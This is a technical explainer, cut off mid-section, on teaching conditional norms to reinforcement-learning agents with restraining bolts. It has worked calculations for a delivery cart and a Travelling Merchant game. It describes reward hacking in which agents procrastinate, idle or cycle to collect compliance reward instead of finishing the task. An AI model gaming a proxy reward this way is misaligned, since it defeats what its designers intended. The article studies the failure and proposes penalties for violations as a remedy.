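# Teaching conditional rules by reward, and why agents collect easy reward instead of doing the task

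## Conditional rules and training by reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program receives a number as reward or punishment after each action and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring the most reward. Researchers have used it to build programs that play Go and video games and that control robots and self-driving cars. Machines that work among people also have to follow rules, many of which apply only under certain conditions. For example, a car has to stop at a pedestrian crossing only when somebody is there.

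The obvious way to teach such a rule is to reward the agent (the program that acts) for complying with it. Agata Ciabattoni and Emery Neufeld of TU Wien explain the problem with this in Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), the source of the crossing example. By the ordinary logic of "if", a car near an empty crossing satisfies the rule just as well as a car that stops for a pedestrian, so it gets the reward in both cases. The longer it drives around empty streets, the more reward it collects. The agent may therefore learn to dawdle instead of driving to its destination, which Ciabattoni and Neufeld call procrastination. This has happened in practice. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) reports agents that got stuck in cycles, prolonging the run to keep collecting reward.

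To see exactly why this happens, one needs a little of the theory of reinforcement learning and a little of the logic of rules.

### Learning from reward

In a simple example, a delivery cart moves along a row of four squares. The cart starts on square 1, a parcel lies on square 2, square 3 is a pedestrian crossing, and the customer lives on square 4. At each step the cart can only go forward or stop.

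A *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. In this example, it consists of the cart's square and whether anyone is on the crossing, which makes 4 × 2 = 8 states. Pedestrians come and go at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the cart's action. An environment with this property is a *Markov decision process*. The cart receives 2 points for picking up the parcel and 10 for delivering it. These points are its *task reward*, the reward for the job it was built to do. An *episode* is one run from square 1 until the cart reaches square 4 or hits a time limit. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. "Always go forward" is a policy, and so is "stop on square 2 while somebody is on the crossing, otherwise go forward".

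To compare policies one adds up the rewards that each brings in, counting late rewards for less than early ones. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much value a reward loses for each step of delay. The *discounted return* of a run with rewards R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on is

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

With γ = 0.9 and an empty crossing, the cart picks up the parcel on its first move, rolls onto the crossing on its second and delivers on its third, so its return is 2 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 10.1. If it stops on square 2 for one step to let a pedestrian across, it delivers one step later and its return falls by 0.81 to 2 + 0.729 × 10 = 9.29.

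At the outset the cart knows none of these numbers. In Q-learning, the method that Neufeld and her various co-authors mostly use, the agent keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it can expect after taking action a in state s. After each step it moves that estimate part of the way towards the reward it has just received plus γ times the best estimate in the state where it has landed:

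Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [R(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α is the fraction of the gap that each update closes. With α = 0.5 and a table full of zeros, the estimate for going forward from square 3 is 0.5 × 10 = 5 after the first delivery. If the next run passes through the same states, the estimate for going forward from square 2 rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. Over further runs, the customer's 10 points also raise the estimates for squares closer to the start. The agent occasionally takes a random action, because otherwise it would never retry actions that looked poor early on.

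The cart's reward does not depend on pedestrians. A return of 10.1 is higher than one of 9.29, so a cart that learns the best policy for its task reward drives straight through an occupied crossing. If the designer wants the cart to stop, the reward must include a term for the rule, and the designer must specify precisely what the rule requires and when.

### Obligations, prohibitions and permissions

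Deontic logic is the branch of logic that studies rules for behaviour, which include obligations (what one must do), prohibitions (what one must not do) and permissions (what one may do). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out the traditional scheme, which defines the other two in terms of obligation. An act is forbidden if leaving it undone is obligatory, and permissible if leaving it undone is not obligatory.

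A *conditional norm* is a rule of the form "do A when B holds". It is usually written O(A|B). Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gives the example O(lock|night), which means that locking the door is obligatory at night. B is the *trigger*, the condition that puts the norm in force. For the cart, the norm is O(stop|pedestrian), where "pedestrian" is short for "the cart is on square 2 and somebody is on the crossing ahead". A prohibition F(A|B) is an obligation not to do A when B holds, or O(¬A|B). The cart has only two actions, so its rule is also a prohibition on going forward.

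An act is permitted in the weak sense if no rule forbids it, and in the strong sense if somebody has explicitly allowed it despite an obligation to the contrary. Suppose a police officer waves the cart on while a pedestrian still stands at the kerb end of the crossing. The strong permission P(forward|pedestrian ∧ waved on), where ∧ means "and", suspends the duty to stop. Being waved on is an *exception*, a further condition under which the norm no longer binds. As Neufeld notes, nobody can violate a permission, so a cart that stays where it is after being waved on has done nothing wrong. In their work on restraining bolts, Neufeld and colleagues admit permissions only as exceptions, as does the Sanskrit philosophical school of Mimamsa.

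Breaking one rule can also trigger another, which sets out what the agent should do next. This second rule is called a contrary-to-duty obligation.

### Why the conditional is true on an empty street

In classical logic, the truth of "if B then A" depends only on whether B and A are true. This gives four cases for the cart.

| Pedestrian (B) | Cart stops (A) | "If B then A" | The obligation to stop |
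|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | true | in force, kept |
| yes | no | false | in force, violated |
| no | yes | true | not in force |
| no | no | true | not in force |

The conditional is false only when there is a pedestrian and the cart drives on. With no pedestrian, it is true whatever the cart does. Mathematicians find this convention useful, and it is harmless for most purposes. But a reward computed from the truth value is the same whether the cart stopped for a pedestrian or had nobody to stop for.

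O(A|B) differs in meaning from the conditional "if there is a pedestrian, the cart stops." If the cart runs the crossing when a pedestrian is there, the conditional is false, but the obligation to stop still holds, which is why the cart has committed a violation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point by comparing obligation with necessity: whatever is necessarily true is true, but what is obligatory may not happen.

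Another argument comes from the empty street, where "if there is a pedestrian, the cart stops" and "if there is a pedestrian, the cart does not stop" are both true because their shared condition is false. Yet a traffic code that requires drivers to stop for pedestrians does not also require them to drive on when there is a pedestrian, even if the street is empty now.

Some philosophers go further and hold that a norm cannot be true or false. The command "Stop!" is neither, although the statement "the law requires cars to stop here" can be true or false. Neufeld discusses this as Jørgensen's dilemma and avoids it by reading O(A|B) as a statement that the norm exists. That seems reasonable for engineering, since a training program only needs to detect whether the agent has kept the rule.

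### Rules over a whole run

Keeping a rule takes a whole run, so the formula that describes it has to deal with time. Linear temporal logic adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Its original version deals with sequences that never end. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, examine the version for sequences that do, which suits training in episodes. Such a sequence is a list of steps, each with the set of labels that are true at it, for instance "pedestrian" and "stop". The two operators that matter most here are:

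- □φ, "always φ": φ holds at every step from now to the last.
- ♢φ, "eventually φ": φ holds at some step from now on, the last included.

On an endless sequence, □♢φ means that φ recurs forever, but on a finite one, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, it means only that φ holds at the last step.

Neufeld offers a proof that no operator of temporal logic can directly represent obligation, for much the same reason that the plain conditional cannot. What a formula can do is pick out the runs in which the agent kept the norm. A *compliance specification* is a formula that is true of a run exactly when the agent did not break the norm in it. For the cart it is

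□(pedestrian → stop)

where the arrow is the "if … then" of the table. The *violation specification* is its negation. To deny that something always holds is to assert that it fails at some point, and "if pedestrian then stop" fails only when there is a pedestrian and the cart does not stop. Hence

¬□(pedestrian → stop) ≡ ♢¬(pedestrian → stop) ≡ ♢(pedestrian ∧ ¬stop).

On a toy grid, the programmer writes the labels by hand. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) concede that having the labels available would be a strong assumption in many real problems, and suggest that a separate technique, such as object detection in images, could supply them. The labels must cover the agent's actions as well as its surroundings, because many norms concern an act regardless of the state it leads to. The cart's norm is one of these, since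 "stop" is an action.

### Keeping track of a formula

A computer can check a formula of this kind step by step, because every such formula has an equivalent *deterministic finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. At each step, the automaton reads the step's labels and moves to its next state. Some states are accepting, and the automaton is in one of them exactly when the run so far satisfies the formula.

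The automaton for □(pedestrian → stop) needs only two states, *kept* and *broken*. It starts in *kept*, which is accepting. A step with a pedestrian and no stop moves it to *broken*, and it can never return to *kept*. Suppose the cart rolls forward from square 1, stops on square 2 for a pedestrian, drives on while the pedestrian is still crossing, and then continues to the customer. The automaton is in *kept* after each of the first two steps. The third step moves it to *broken*, where it stays even though the last step doesn't violate the rule. The automaton for the violation specification has the same two states, but *broken* is the accepting one.

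If no pedestrian ever appears, the compliance automaton stays in *kept*. Neufeld and colleagues state the general proposition that the automaton for a conditional compliance specification is in an accepting state after every step as long as the trigger stays false.

For the crossing rule the automaton has little to remember, since the trigger and the required action fall in the same step. Other rules have a trigger that lies in the past. Neufeld and colleagues test their methods on a simulated merchant who crosses a grid, gathers wood and ore, and sells them at a market. One of its rules is that, starting from when it is at home, it must visit the market before sundown. The violation specification is

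♢(home ∧ (¬market U sundown))

where U is "until": at some point the merchant was at home, and from then on it was not at the market until the sun went down. Now put the merchant on a road in mid-afternoon. Whether it still owes a visit depends on where it has been, and neither its square nor the hour need reveal that. A policy that looks only at the present square would have to treat a merchant who has discharged the duty and one who has not in the same way.

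Using the automaton as memory solves this. Three internal states are enough for this rule: no visit owed, visit owed, and deadline missed. The agent then learns over pairs of an environment state and an automaton state, so a reward that depended on the run's history now depends only on the current pair and the action. Neufeld and colleagues, building on earlier work by Ronen Brafman and others, show that a policy optimal over the pairs is also optimal for the original problem with its history-dependent rewards. However, learning over pairs requires a larger table. The cart's 8 states become up to 16 with one two-state automaton, and each further rule multiplies the number again.

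With this machinery, a designer can attach reward to any formula that an automaton can track. The restraining bolt is one method for doing this, and it adds reward when an agent's run satisfies a logical formula. Reward attached this way is a *proxy reward*, meaning the reward actually computed in training, which stands in for what the designer wants. *Reward hacking* is scoring well on the proxy reward while doing badly at what the designer wanted. For example, a cart that parks on square 1 keeps □(pedestrian → stop) true until the time limit but leaves the parcel on square 2.

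## Why rewarding compliance pays the agent for delay

Whether the cart parks depends on how much reward it gets for keeping the rule. Suppose it receives r points after every step at which □(pedestrian → stop) is still true. With γ = 0.9 and an empty crossing, the direct trip takes three steps and yields 10.1 + r(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 10.1 + 2.71r. On square 1 the trigger is never true, so a parked cart collects r at every step. Without a time limit, this adds up to r + 0.9r + 0.81r + … = r/(1 − 0.9) = 10r.

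At r = 1, the trip brings 12.81 and parking brings 10, so the cart sets off. At r = 2, the trip brings 15.52 and parking brings 20, so the cart stays parked. A time limit changes this only if it is shorter than 15 steps. The designer therefore needs an r large enough to make the cart stop for pedestrians but small enough that the trip still brings more reward than parking. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan describe an environment in which no such r exists. They were using the restraining bolt, which other researchers had designed for a different kind of requirement.

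### How the restraining bolt works

In Star Wars, a restraining bolt is a device that owners fit to a droid to limit what it can do. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, borrowed the name for an add-on to a learning agent. One of their examples is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. The robot knows where it is and where the items and the people are, and it earns reward for each delivery. It cannot tell the guests apart or remember who has had what. Its owner wants every guest to get exactly one drink and one snack, and no minor to get alcohol. The bolt has its own sensors for the guests' identity, their age and the items they have received. It works as follows:

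1. The owner writes the requirement as a temporal-logic formula φ, using labels that the bolt can detect, and attaches a reward r to it.
2. A program translates φ into an automaton.
3. After each step, the bolt reads the current labels, moves the automaton to its next state and passes that state to the robot. The robot learns how far the requirement has progressed, but not how old anyone is.
4. If the automaton's new state is accepting, the bolt adds r to the robot's reward.
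5. The robot learns with an ordinary method, such as Q-learning, over pairs of an automaton state and a state of its own.

If q′ is the automaton's state after the step, the reward that the robot learns from is

R′ = R(s, a, s′) + r if q′ is accepting, and R′ = R(s, a, s′) otherwise.

Here R is the task reward for taking action a in state s and landing in s′. With several formulas, the bolt runs one automaton for each and adds their rewards. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that learning over these pairs can find the best policy even when the agent never sees the labels the formulas refer to.

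Unlike a *shield*, a monitor that blocks unsafe actions, the bolt leaves every action possible. The robot weighs r against its other rewards, and De Giacomo and colleagues do not guarantee that it will meet the requirement even after training. They also treat choosing the size of r as a separate problem, though the bolt's designer has to know the order of magnitude of the agent's own rewards.

De Giacomo and colleagues tested the method in simulation. In the video game Breakout, the agent had to clear the bricks column by column from left to right. In a children's game on a grid of 5 × 7 cells, a robot had to visit cells of matching colours in a fixed order. At a party with two guests, the serving robot settled on a policy that met the requirement after about a minute of simulation. They set the training times long enough for a conforming policy to emerge in every case, so the results show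 that the method can work but provide little evidence of how reliably it does.

All of these requirements describe a job with an end. The training software stopped an episode as soon as the formula came true, when it could no longer come true, or after a maximum number of actions. An agent that earns r by finishing the job can therefore collect r only once. Each step of delay multiplies the value of r by γ, so the agent gains nothing by waiting.

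### From jobs to norms

Neufeld and colleagues used the same device for norms, with the compliance specification □(B → A) as the formula. This formula is true from the first step, so an episode that ended when the formula became true would end immediately. The episode therefore has to continue, and the bolt gives a reward of r after every step without a violation, including every step before the trigger B first occurs.

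Neufeld and colleagues devote only one sentence to the agents that got stuck in cycles, and they don't give the size of r or the number of runs. So it is hard to tell whether cycling was the best policy under those rewards or whether the agents had failed to learn a better one.

A steady reward can mislead an agent while it is still learning. Suppose all the estimates in an agent's table start at 0, its learning rate is 0.5, γ = 0.9, and the steady reward r is 10. If the agent first tries an action that leaves it in the same state, its estimate for that action rises from 0 to 5. A second try raises the estimate to 5 + 0.5 × (10 + 0.9 × 5 − 5) = 9.75. The estimates for the untried actions are still 0, so the agent repeats the first action until a random choice takes it elsewhere. With enough random choices, it would eventually learn what the other actions are worth, but a reward many steps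 away takes a long time to find.

A compliance score would not reveal the problem, since an agent that idles where the trigger is false has a perfect record. Logicians call a conditional *vacuously* true when its condition never holds. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) gives an example from FrozenLake, a small grid game used as a benchmark, in which two routes succeed equally well but only one satisfies part of the specification vacuously. According to the same paper, research on rewards from temporal logic, including restraining bolts, has mainly measured whether a method improves results such as satisfaction and return. Detecting idling would also require counting how often the trigger occurred.

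### The Travelling Merchant

Neufeld and colleagues work through an example by hand to show that the rewards themselves, and not only the learning, can cause the problem. The example comes from the Travelling Merchant, a game that Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni created in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* to test how well existing safety methods could teach norms.

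On its way to the market, the merchant can extract wood from trees and ore from rocks. It earns points for each item it gathers and each item it unloads at the market, and it loses points for unloading anywhere else. In dangerous areas, bandits attack it. The merchant can end the attack by fighting or by handing over its goods. It can also try to escape, but the designers set the probability of failure to 1 for simplicity, so trying to escape leaves it where it was, still under attack.

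In the 2024 version of the game, the merchant cannot turn back. After 3,000 episodes of training without any norms, it takes the route with the most resources and fights whenever bandits attack. The game suits the study of norms because the merchant can lose points by obeying them. A ban on taking wood, for instance, prevents it from collecting goods it could sell.

### Three policies and no suitable reward

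The worked example uses a small map with one dangerous area, one rock and one tree. Extracting a resource earns 50 points, and unloading it at the market earns another 100. The norm forbids extracting wood, so its compliance specification is □(at tree → ¬extract). The bolt gives the agent a reward of r for each step the automaton is in an accepting state.

The calculation starts with the merchant under attack in the dangerous area. If the merchant fights its way out, it reaches the rock after 2 steps, the tree after 4 and the market after 10. To keep the sums simple, Neufeld and colleagues let it fight and move, or extract and move, in a single step, so taking the wood adds no time. They compare three policies.

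Under policy 1, the merchant obeys the norm and does its job. It fights, extracts the ore, leaves the tree alone and sells the ore. It collects r ten times on the way, so the value of the policy (its expected discounted return) is

V₁ = 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹).

Under policy 2, it takes the wood as well and sells both items. It misses one payment, at the step where it breaks the norm:

V₂ = 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴.

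Under policy 3, it stays in the dangerous area and keeps trying to escape, although every attempt fails. After 15 attempts it reaches its damage limit and loses 50 points. Until then it has not been near a tree, so it has collected r fifteen times:

V₃ = r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵.

The designer wants policy 1 to have the highest value. It beats policy 2 if the payment that the merchant loses by taking the wood is worth more than the wood, that is, if rγ⁴ > 50γ⁴ + 100γ¹⁰. Dividing by γ⁴ gives

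r > 50 + 100γ⁶.

Policy 1 beats policy 3 if the five extra payments are worth less than the ore and the avoided punishment together, that is, if r(γ¹⁰ + … + γ¹⁴) < 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + 50γ¹⁵. This gives

r < (50 + 100γ⁸ + 50γ¹³) / (γ⁸(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴)).

At γ = 0.9, which Neufeld and colleagues call a typical value, the merchant obeys only if r is above 103.14 and finishes the job only if r is below 59.99, so no value of r achieves both.

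Putting a few values of r into the three formulas gives totals that the paper does not print, with γ = 0.9 throughout:

| r | Policy 1: obey and deliver | Policy 2: take the wood | Policy 3: stay under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 401.0 | **435.9** | 386.8 |
| 80 | 596.4 | 611.6 | **625.0** |
| 110 | 791.8 | 787.3 | **863.2** |

Policy 1 is never the best policy. As r rises past about 73.6, the best policy changes from taking the wood to staying under attack. Protecting the tree takes a much larger r, and by then the merchant no longer goes near it. Rescaling the rewards doesn't help either, because multiplying all the points in the game by ten also raises both limits on r tenfold.

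### How far the result reaches

In the Robohub article, Ciabattoni and Neufeld claim that in some scenarios the agent will either ignore the norms or procrastinate, whatever rewards the designer chooses. The merchant is such a scenario, given the rules of the example and γ = 0.9. This does not mean that rewarding compliance always fails. The calculations below, which are not in the published work, change the example's assumptions to show what the result depends on.

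At a discount factor of γ = 0.8, policy 1 is the best of the three for any r between about 76.2 and 123.3. This range shrinks as γ rises and disappears near γ = 0.844. At γ = 0.999, the value De Giacomo and colleagues used in their experiments, no r works, because it would have to be both above 149.4 and below 40.1. The range shrinks because the five extra payments come late, at steps 10 to 14, and a high γ gives late payments nearly their full weight.

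Neufeld and colleagues object to choosing another γ because the designer may already have tuned it to help the agent learn its main task. The objection is reasonable, since γ also determines how much the task's reward counts. The 100 points for selling the ore, ten steps away, are worth 34.9 at the start when γ = 0.9, but only 10.7 when γ = 0.8.

**The price of a violation.** The formula for policy 2 charges the merchant one payment for taking the wood, as if the automaton then returned to its starting state. Neufeld and colleagues do introduce a reset of this kind later in the paper, for a different version of the bolt. Without a reset, the automaton never leaves its *broken* state, and a merchant that takes the wood at step 4 loses the payments for steps 4 to 9, six in all. Policy 1 now beats policy 2 if

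r > (50 + 100γ⁶) / (1 + γ + … + γ⁵).

At γ = 0.9, the lower limit falls from 103.1 to about 22.0. The upper limit is still 60.0, so any r between the two makes policy 1 the best of the three. But on maps with more than one tree, the harsher penalty gives the merchant no reason to spare the next tree after the first violation, because it has no compliance rewards left to lose.

**Room for delay.** The damage limit also matters, because it cuts off the payments after 15 steps and adds a punishment. Suppose the merchant could stay in the dangerous area for ever, unpunished. It would then collect r/(1 − γ) in total, and policy 1 would beat staying only if

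r < (1 − γ)(50/γ⁸ + 100).

At γ = 0.9 the upper limit on r is about 21.6, just below the 22.0 needed for obedience even with the harsher penalty, so again no r works. At γ = 0.89, values of r from about 21.8 to 25.0 would work.

Policy 3 gives up the job altogether, but a merchant may also gain by wasting some time and then doing it. Suppose it makes one failed attempt to escape, then fights its way out and follows policy 1. All its task rewards arrive one step later. At γ = 0.9 they were worth 75.4, so the delay reduces their value by a tenth, about 7.5 points. In return, the merchant collects an eleventh compliance reward at the end, worth 0.349r. Wasting the step therefore increases its total discounted reward if r is above 21.6, the same threshold as for staying forever. The thresholds match because each further wasted step brings the same gain and loss, both multiplied by 0.9, so if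 one wasted step is worthwhile, so is every other.

Neufeld and colleagues do not include this policy in their comparison, but the game as they describe it seems to allow it. With the harsher charge and r = 50, obeying and delivering without delay brings 401.0, and giving up brings 386.8. A merchant that fails to escape fourteen times, just short of the damage limit, and then does its job collects 477.4. If the merchant can do this, their conclusion at γ = 0.9 holds even when a violation forfeits all later payments. At γ = 0.8, the upper limit falls from 123.3 to 79.6 but stays above the 76.2 needed for obedience, even with the original charge.

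De Giacomo and colleagues allow a special label, "Done", which becomes true when an episode ends. A designer can use it to require both that the episode is over and that the agent never broke the norm, so that the bolt gives the reward r once, at the end. If the merchant receives r together with its last task reward, policy 1 beats policy 2 at γ = 0.9 for any r above 194.1. Policy 1 also beats policy 3 however large r is, because staying under attack only delays the reward from step 10 to step 15.

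So the merchant lingered because the reward was repeated. A single reward at the end has its own problems. It requires a task that ends, and a large r makes any quick ending attractive, including a quick failure if failures count as endings. The agent also has to get through a whole episode before it learns anything about the reward. De Giacomo and colleagues shorten the wait by giving part of the reward early, as the automaton makes progress. But only certain kinds of added reward are sure to leave the best policy unchanged.

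Rewarding compliance at every step can still work, as it does for the delivery cart. Suppose γ is 0.9, the cart is on square 2, and a pedestrian needs one step to clear the crossing. If the cart drives on, it misses one compliance reward r and delivers at the next step, for a return of 0.9(10 + r) = 9 + 0.9r. If it stops, it delivers one step later with all its compliance rewards, for a return of 8.1 + 2.71r. Stopping is better for any r above about 0.5. Wasting a step on square 1 reduces the trip's 10.1 points by a tenth but adds one more compliance reward, worth 0.729r, so it raises the return only if r is above about 1.39. Any r between these limits makes the cart stop for the pedestrian and otherwise go straight to the customer.

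The cart and the merchant differ in how much they lose by obeying. Stopping delays the cart by one step. Leaving the wood loses the merchant almost half of what it could otherwise earn from its task at γ = 0.9. Making up for that loss takes a large r, which also makes waiting profitable.

In 2024, Xiao, Li and Wang published a method that trains neural networks to satisfy a temporal-logic formula. Neufeld and colleagues inferred in 2026 that this method is subject to the same procrastination, because it rewards compliance. The risk is real, but whether a given agent procrastinates also depends on how much reward it loses by following the norm and whether it has somewhere to wait. Neufeld and colleagues' own solution was to punish violations instead of rewarding compliance.

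## Punishing violations instead of rewarding compliance

In 1958 the logician Alan Ross Anderson proposed defining obligation in terms of punishment. As Smiley summarises it in *Relative necessity* (online 2014), an act is forbidden if doing it entails a sanction, and obligatory if omitting it does. Anderson left the sanction unspecified. Given a symbol for it, "A is obligatory" becomes "necessarily, if A does not happen, the sanction follows", which uses necessity in place of any word for duty.

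This is doubtful as a description of human law, since many people break rules and escape punishment. It suits reinforcement learning better, because an agent's designer decides what reward follows each step and can punish every violation that the labels reveal.

### From sanction to penalty

In 2024 Neufeld and colleagues turned Anderson's sanction into a number. Their *normative restraining bolt* has the same parts as the original bolt, with one automaton for each formula, but each formula now describes a violation and carries a negative reward. With violation specifications ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on, and penalties r₁, r₂ and so on, the agent learns from

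R′ = R(s, a) − (the sum of rᵢ over every ψᵢ whose automaton is in an accepting state after the step).

A designer who already has a compliance specification only needs to negate it to specify violations, as with the crossing rule. For any norm O(A|B), negating □(B → A) gives ♢(B ∧ ¬A), "eventually B and not A". On an empty street this formula stays false whatever the cart does, so the bolt does not change the cart's reward.

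### The merchant with penalties

Neufeld and colleagues do not rerun their small merchant example with penalties, but the sums are short. The three policies are the same as before: obey and deliver the ore, take the forbidden wood as well, or stay under attack until the damage limit. If the merchant loses r at the step where it takes the wood, their values are

V₁ = 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰

V₂ = 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ − rγ⁴

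V₃ = −50γ¹⁵.

Policy 1 beats policy 2 if r > 50 + 100γ⁶, which is 103.14 at γ = 0.9, the same as the old lower limit. Policy 1 beats policy 3 for every r, because V₁ is positive, V₃ is negative and neither depends on r, so the old upper limit of 59.99 no longer applies.

| r | Policy 1: obey and deliver | Policy 2: take the wood | Policy 3: stay under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75.4 | **110.2** | −10.3 |
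| 80 | 75.4 | **90.6** | −10.3 |
| 110 | **75.4** | 70.9 | −10.3 |

Delaying the job no longer increases the reward either. Each failed attempt to escape now multiplies the 75.4 points by 0.9, so a merchant that fails fourteen times and then fights its way out, obeys and delivers gets 17.2 points. With a compliance reward of 50 per step, the same behaviour earned more than obeying at once.

The table also shows how Anderson's sanction differs from the bolt's penalty. In the logic, the sanction only marks an act as wrong, whereas the bolt's penalty has a size. At r = 80, the merchant does best to take the wood and accept the penalty.

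### A constant difference per step

Paying for compliance and charging for violations look like two ways of writing the same incentive, and in some tasks they are. Let c be 1 if the violation automaton is in an accepting state after a given step, and 0 otherwise. The compliance automaton accepts exactly when the violation automaton does not, so the original bolt adds r(1 − c) at that step. The normative bolt adds −rc. The difference is

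r(1 − c) − (−rc) = r,

whatever the agent did. Over a run of T steps, the discounted return under compliance rewards therefore exceeds the return under penalties by

r(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) = r(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ).

The agent's behaviour affects this amount only through T, so the choice of method matters when the agent can influence how long an episode lasts. If every episode lasts exactly 100 steps, or if no episode ever ends, the amount is the same for all policies and both methods rank them the same way. For example, a robot that patrols a warehouse for a fixed shift would gain nothing by dawdling under either method.

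The merchant can collect more compliance reward by taking longer. At r = 110, compliance rewards add 716.5 points each to policies 1 and 2, which last ten steps, and 873.5 points to policy 3, which lasts fifteen. The extra 157 points outweigh the 86 points by which policy 1 is otherwise better than policy 3. The limit of 103.14 did not move because policies 1 and 2 take equally long.

For the delivery cart, the lower limit does change when a penalty replaces the reward. Waiting on square 2 for a pedestrian delays delivery by one step and loses the cart 0.9 points, so the penalty must exceed 0.9 to make it wait. A compliance reward of about 0.5 was enough because the wait itself earned an extra reward. But that reward also had to stay below about 1.39, or the cart would waste time on square 1. A penalty for driving through pedestrians, however large, gives the cart no reason to linger on an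 empty street.

Apart from any effect on which policy is best, penalties also help during learning. A steady reward raises the estimated value of idling above that of actions the agent has not tried, so the agent may keep idling. With penalties instead, an idle step's estimated value stays at zero, equal to that of the untried actions.

### Resetting the automaton

In the sums above, the merchant loses r once for taking the wood. Without a reset, the violation automaton would stay in its accepting state, and the bolt would subtract r at every step until the episode ended. As with compliance rewards, the merchant would then have no reason to spare a second tree. The length of the run would also matter again, but in the opposite direction, because a merchant that had broken the rule once would gain by ending the episode quickly, even by failing.

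Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton. As soon as it enters an accepting state, the bolt subtracts r once and the automaton returns to its initial state without reading any further labels. The bolt then subtracts r again at the next violation.

This doesn't work for a duty that lasts for a while, which they call a maintenance obligation. Suppose a driver who enters a tunnel must keep the headlights on until the exit. With D for the end of the period, the violation specification is

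♢(B ∧ (¬D U ¬A)),

meaning that A failed at some point after the trigger, before D had passed. If the driver switches the lights off for three steps in the middle of the tunnel, the penalty should apply three times. An automaton that went back to its initial state after the first dark step would lose track of the fact that the car is in a tunnel, because the entrance lies behind it. So for these rules the automaton returns to the state it was in just before the violation, with the duty still in force.

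In the 2025 sequel, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan build the reset into the definition of the environment, so each violation counts exactly once. They prove that a policy which does best on every norm's penalty also minimises the expected discounted number of violations of each norm. At γ = 0.9, for example, a violation ten steps from now counts about a third as much as one now, so an agent that cannot avoid a violation still benefits from postponing it.

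### What to do after breaking a rule

Separate penalties also solve a problem that had troubled logicians for decades, which is how to handle contrary-to-duty obligations. These are rules about what to do when you break another rule. A standard example, which Neufeld discusses in his dissertation, is the "gentle murder": you ought not to murder, but if you do, you ought to murder gently. Some of these rules let the offender make up for the first violation, as when the law lets somebody pay compensation. Others, like the rule to murder gently, only limit the damage.

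The merchant has a milder version. In the "pacifist" rule set, it must keep out of dangerous areas, and if bandits attack it in one, it must hand over its goods instead of fighting. A designer might try to put both rules into a single compliance specification:

□¬danger ∧ □((danger ∧ attack) → unload).

If the merchant never enters a dangerous area, the second half is vacuously true. If it does enter one, the first half is false, and so is the whole formula, whatever the merchant does next. The formula is equivalent to □¬danger, so the second rule has no effect. In their 2022 paper, Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni prove that this happens to contrary-to-duty obligations in general, except when there are further conflicting rules.

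They also examine a more lenient formula, which accepts a run if the merchant makes up for every violation by following the second rule. Under mild assumptions, this time the first rule has no effect. They worked out the best paths on their map by hand and found that the strict formula keeps the merchant at home, because the only way out leads through a dangerous area. The lenient formula lets it walk through both dangerous areas, although it could have avoided the second.

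Two separate penalties distinguish all the cases. With the values that Neufeld and colleagues chose in 2024, 5 points for being in a dangerous area and 120 for failing to unload under attack, one step in the area compares as follows:

| What the merchant does | Strict formula | Lenient formula | Separate penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| stays out | true | true | 0 |
| enters and unloads | false | true | −5 |
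| enters and fights | false | false | −125 |

After 5,000 episodes of training, the merchant handed over its goods in the first dangerous area, which it could not avoid, and went around the second, even though the road through it had more resources. Entering would have meant either giving up its load or losing another 120 points, on top of a penalty of 5 that looks too small to keep it out by itself. Neufeld and colleagues note that the reset was essential. Without it, the penalty for the first area would have continued whether or not the merchant entered the second, so it would have had no reason to stay out.

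The experiment does not test whether penalties stop procrastination, because the designers set the game so that the merchant must keep moving towards the market. They explain in the 2025 paper that this setting stops the merchant from getting trapped around its home. Without the setting, and with the ban on dangerous areas as its only norm, the merchant circled near home until time ran out.

This looks like procrastination but has a different cause. The merchant earned nothing by circling. It stayed because its only road to the market required breaking the rule, and the penalty was larger than the reward for the trip. The same can happen to the cart. Suppose a rule banned it from driving onto the crossing at all, with a penalty of p. From square 2, delivering the parcel would then earn 9 − p points and staying put would earn 0, so for any p above 9 the cart would pick up its parcel and go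 no further. In the small merchant example, r has no upper limit because the merchant can do its job without breaking the rule.

The 2024 paper illustrates each of its case studies with a single path through the map and reports no rates over repeated training. Better evidence on contrary-to-duty obligations comes from Pac-Man, the arcade game in which the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. In 2026 Neufeld and colleagues trained Pac-Man agents with neural networks instead of a table. One rule forbade eating ghosts. Another required the agent to eat one before its score reached 100, so it could not obey both. A third required it to stand still for a turn each time it ate a ghost.

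Agents trained without norms broke this third rule about 3.4 times per game. With penalties, agents trained by a deep version of Q-learning never broke it, and agents trained by proximal policy optimisation, another common method, broke it about three times in a thousand games. Both kinds still ate roughly one ghost per game, so they had many chances to break it. The figures average 20 separately trained policies, each playing 10,000 games.

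### An exception that pays

Nobody can violate a permission, so a permission has no violation specification. Neufeld and colleagues handle it with a payment that cancels a penalty. In their "environmentally friendly" rule set, the merchant may not extract wood, except when it is carrying none. The bolt contains two formulas:

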